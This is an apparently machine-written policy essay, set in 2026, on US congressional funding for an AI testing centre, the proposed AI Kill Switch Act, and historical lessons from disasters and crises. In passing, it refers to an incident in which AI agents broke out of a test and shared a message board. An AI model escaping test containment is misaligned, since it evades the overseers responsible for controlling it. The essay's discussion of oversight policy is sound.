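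The committee approved the bill on 25 June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By mid-September, neither it nor any of the related bills had reached the full House, although Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that House Republicans still hope to pass the package before a Democratic majority takes over on 3 January 2027, and again gives the centre's proposed budget as $100 million.

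The bill would authorise spending on the centre up to a certain amount, but Congress would have to provide the money through a separate appropriation. Congress hasn't passed the 2027 appropriations, and the government is running on a temporary measure that expires on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Such measures usually continue the previous year's spending, so the centre presumably still receives about $10 million a year.

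The sums are small by federal standards. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* proposes $81 billion for the group of agencies that includes NIST. Even $100 million would be about 0.12% of that, so lack of money probably isn't the main reason for the delay.

### Why money tends to follow disasters

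Politicians may have more to gain from paying after a disaster than before one. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The president's party won more votes in counties that received more relief money, but it gained no measurable support from spending on preparedness.

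Healy and Malhotra also related preparedness spending to later damage, and estimated that each dollar prevented about $15 of damage. If they are right, voters were rewarding relief, the less useful kind of spending. For example, a president might refuse a county $10 million for flood defences, then send $50 million in relief after a flood does $150 million of damage that the defences would have prevented. More of the county's residents would then vote for the president's party, even though the county would be far worse off.

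The $15 is much higher than the $6 that the National Institute of Building Sciences estimated for federal grants. The institute modelled its figure, while Healy and Malhotra inferred theirs from past spending and damage. Their figure is less certain because places that spend more on preparedness may differ in other ways that reduce damage. Neither ratio measures what a dollar spent on AI evaluation would save. The finding about votes is more likely to apply to AI, because a successful AI safeguard is at least as hard for voters to see as a flood that didn't happen.

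Voters may already care enough about AI to change this. In one exit poll after the November 2026 elections, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for their effect on electricity prices and the landscape. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Those measures don't fund testing or incident response, and they look more like the backlash that the Institute for Progress feared than a reward for preparing.

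### The 2026 incidents as warnings

The Hugging Face attack gave Congress a fairly clear warning and did the public little harm. The day after OpenAI disclosed its role, Obernolte told a hearing that the attack showed how urgent the testing centre's work was, and Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more resources. But Obernolte had already proposed $100 million in June, and the committee had approved the bill before anyone outside the companies knew about the attack. More than four months later, the centre's budget hadn't changed.

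The attack led to proposals for new powers. Two days after the disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day.

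Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack that preceded it. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during "structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack began in a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had never released. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year, but it was still in committee in late November.

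Other responses have created no new powers so far. Senator Edward Markey proposed a five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and risks from AI, according to ExecutiveGov. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new caucus of more than two dozen House members that intends to be a "rapid-response body" when AI systems malfunction. The caucus can call experts and inform colleagues, but it can't order a company to do anything. Trahan is also revising the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on advanced AI, to expand incident reporting. The incidents may have strengthened that bill, but they didn't prompt it, because it also grew out of the June draft.

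AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that leading proposals in Congress now include compulsory incident reporting and continuous independent evaluation, but that lawmakers haven't agreed on which to pass. President Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves and could veto a bill he disliked. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, is nevertheless more optimistic than she was a year ago and sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. A warning of this size didn't bring money or powers quickly, but four months that included an election campaign are too short to show that the warnings failed.

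A warning that people feel personally can prompt action much faster. In the summer of 1962, Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Senator Estes Kefauver had been struggling to pass a bill on the drug industry. Less than three months after the story reached the front pages, the president signed a version of the bill that required companies to prove their drugs were effective and strengthened safety controls. The Hugging Face attack, by contrast, harmed a company whose products most voters have never used.

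The thalidomide case also supports building capacity early. The United States escaped most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the drug without better evidence. Her agency could demand that evidence under a 1938 law, which Congress passed after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people.

### What a crisis can buy

The response to COVID-19 is the best recent example of governments building capacity after the danger was clear. American regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Governments had paid for factories and doses before the trials finished, which they would not normally have done. However, the first vaccines relied on years of earlier research into related viruses and the technique used to make the vaccines.

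The UK had no comparable head start in contact tracing, and its existing system was far too small. The government budgeted £37 billion over two years for testing and tracing, and in March 2021 a parliamentary committee said there was still no clear evidence to judge its overall effectiveness. AI testing probably resembles both cases. A government could buy computing power in a crisis, but it would struggle to find hundreds of experienced evaluators, and companies would compete for the same people.

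Building an institution early risks committing it to the wrong threat. If Congress had designed a testing centre in 2023 around chatbots that give dangerous advice on chemistry, the centre might have been poorly equipped for agents that break out of a test and share a message board. The UK's influenza plan shows how long a mistaken assumption can last once officials have built a strategy on it.

Governments that wait for a crisis may still prepare for the wrong one, because they tend to prepare for the one they have just had. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States moved its disaster agency into a new department whose main concern was terrorism. Critics partly blamed this change for the slow response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

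The American testing centre has so far, if anything, changed direction too easily. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name and shifted the emphasis to innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Obernolte says the centre kept many of the same functions, and he wants a law making it permanent, partly so that each new administration doesn't start its own agency. Such a law would protect the centre's work from a change of president, but it could make a poorly chosen mission harder to correct.

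Some campaigners want to slow AI development to allow more time to prepare, rather than prepare faster. Irreplaceable, a group that wants to halt the development of all frontier AI, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. A pause would help, but Congress would first have to agree to it, and it has yet to agree on much milder measures.

A smaller programme could prepare only what is hard to speed up later, such as a core of experienced staff, secure records and draft emergency powers. Suppose this costs $20 million a year and cuts the building time in the third row of the earlier table from 24 months to 15. It would reduce the extra damage from $1 billion to $250 million, so it would be worth the cost if the warning came within 37 years. Running the full programme from the start would cost another $80 million a year and avoid the remaining $250 million of damage, so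 the extra spending is worthwhile only if the warning comes within about three years.
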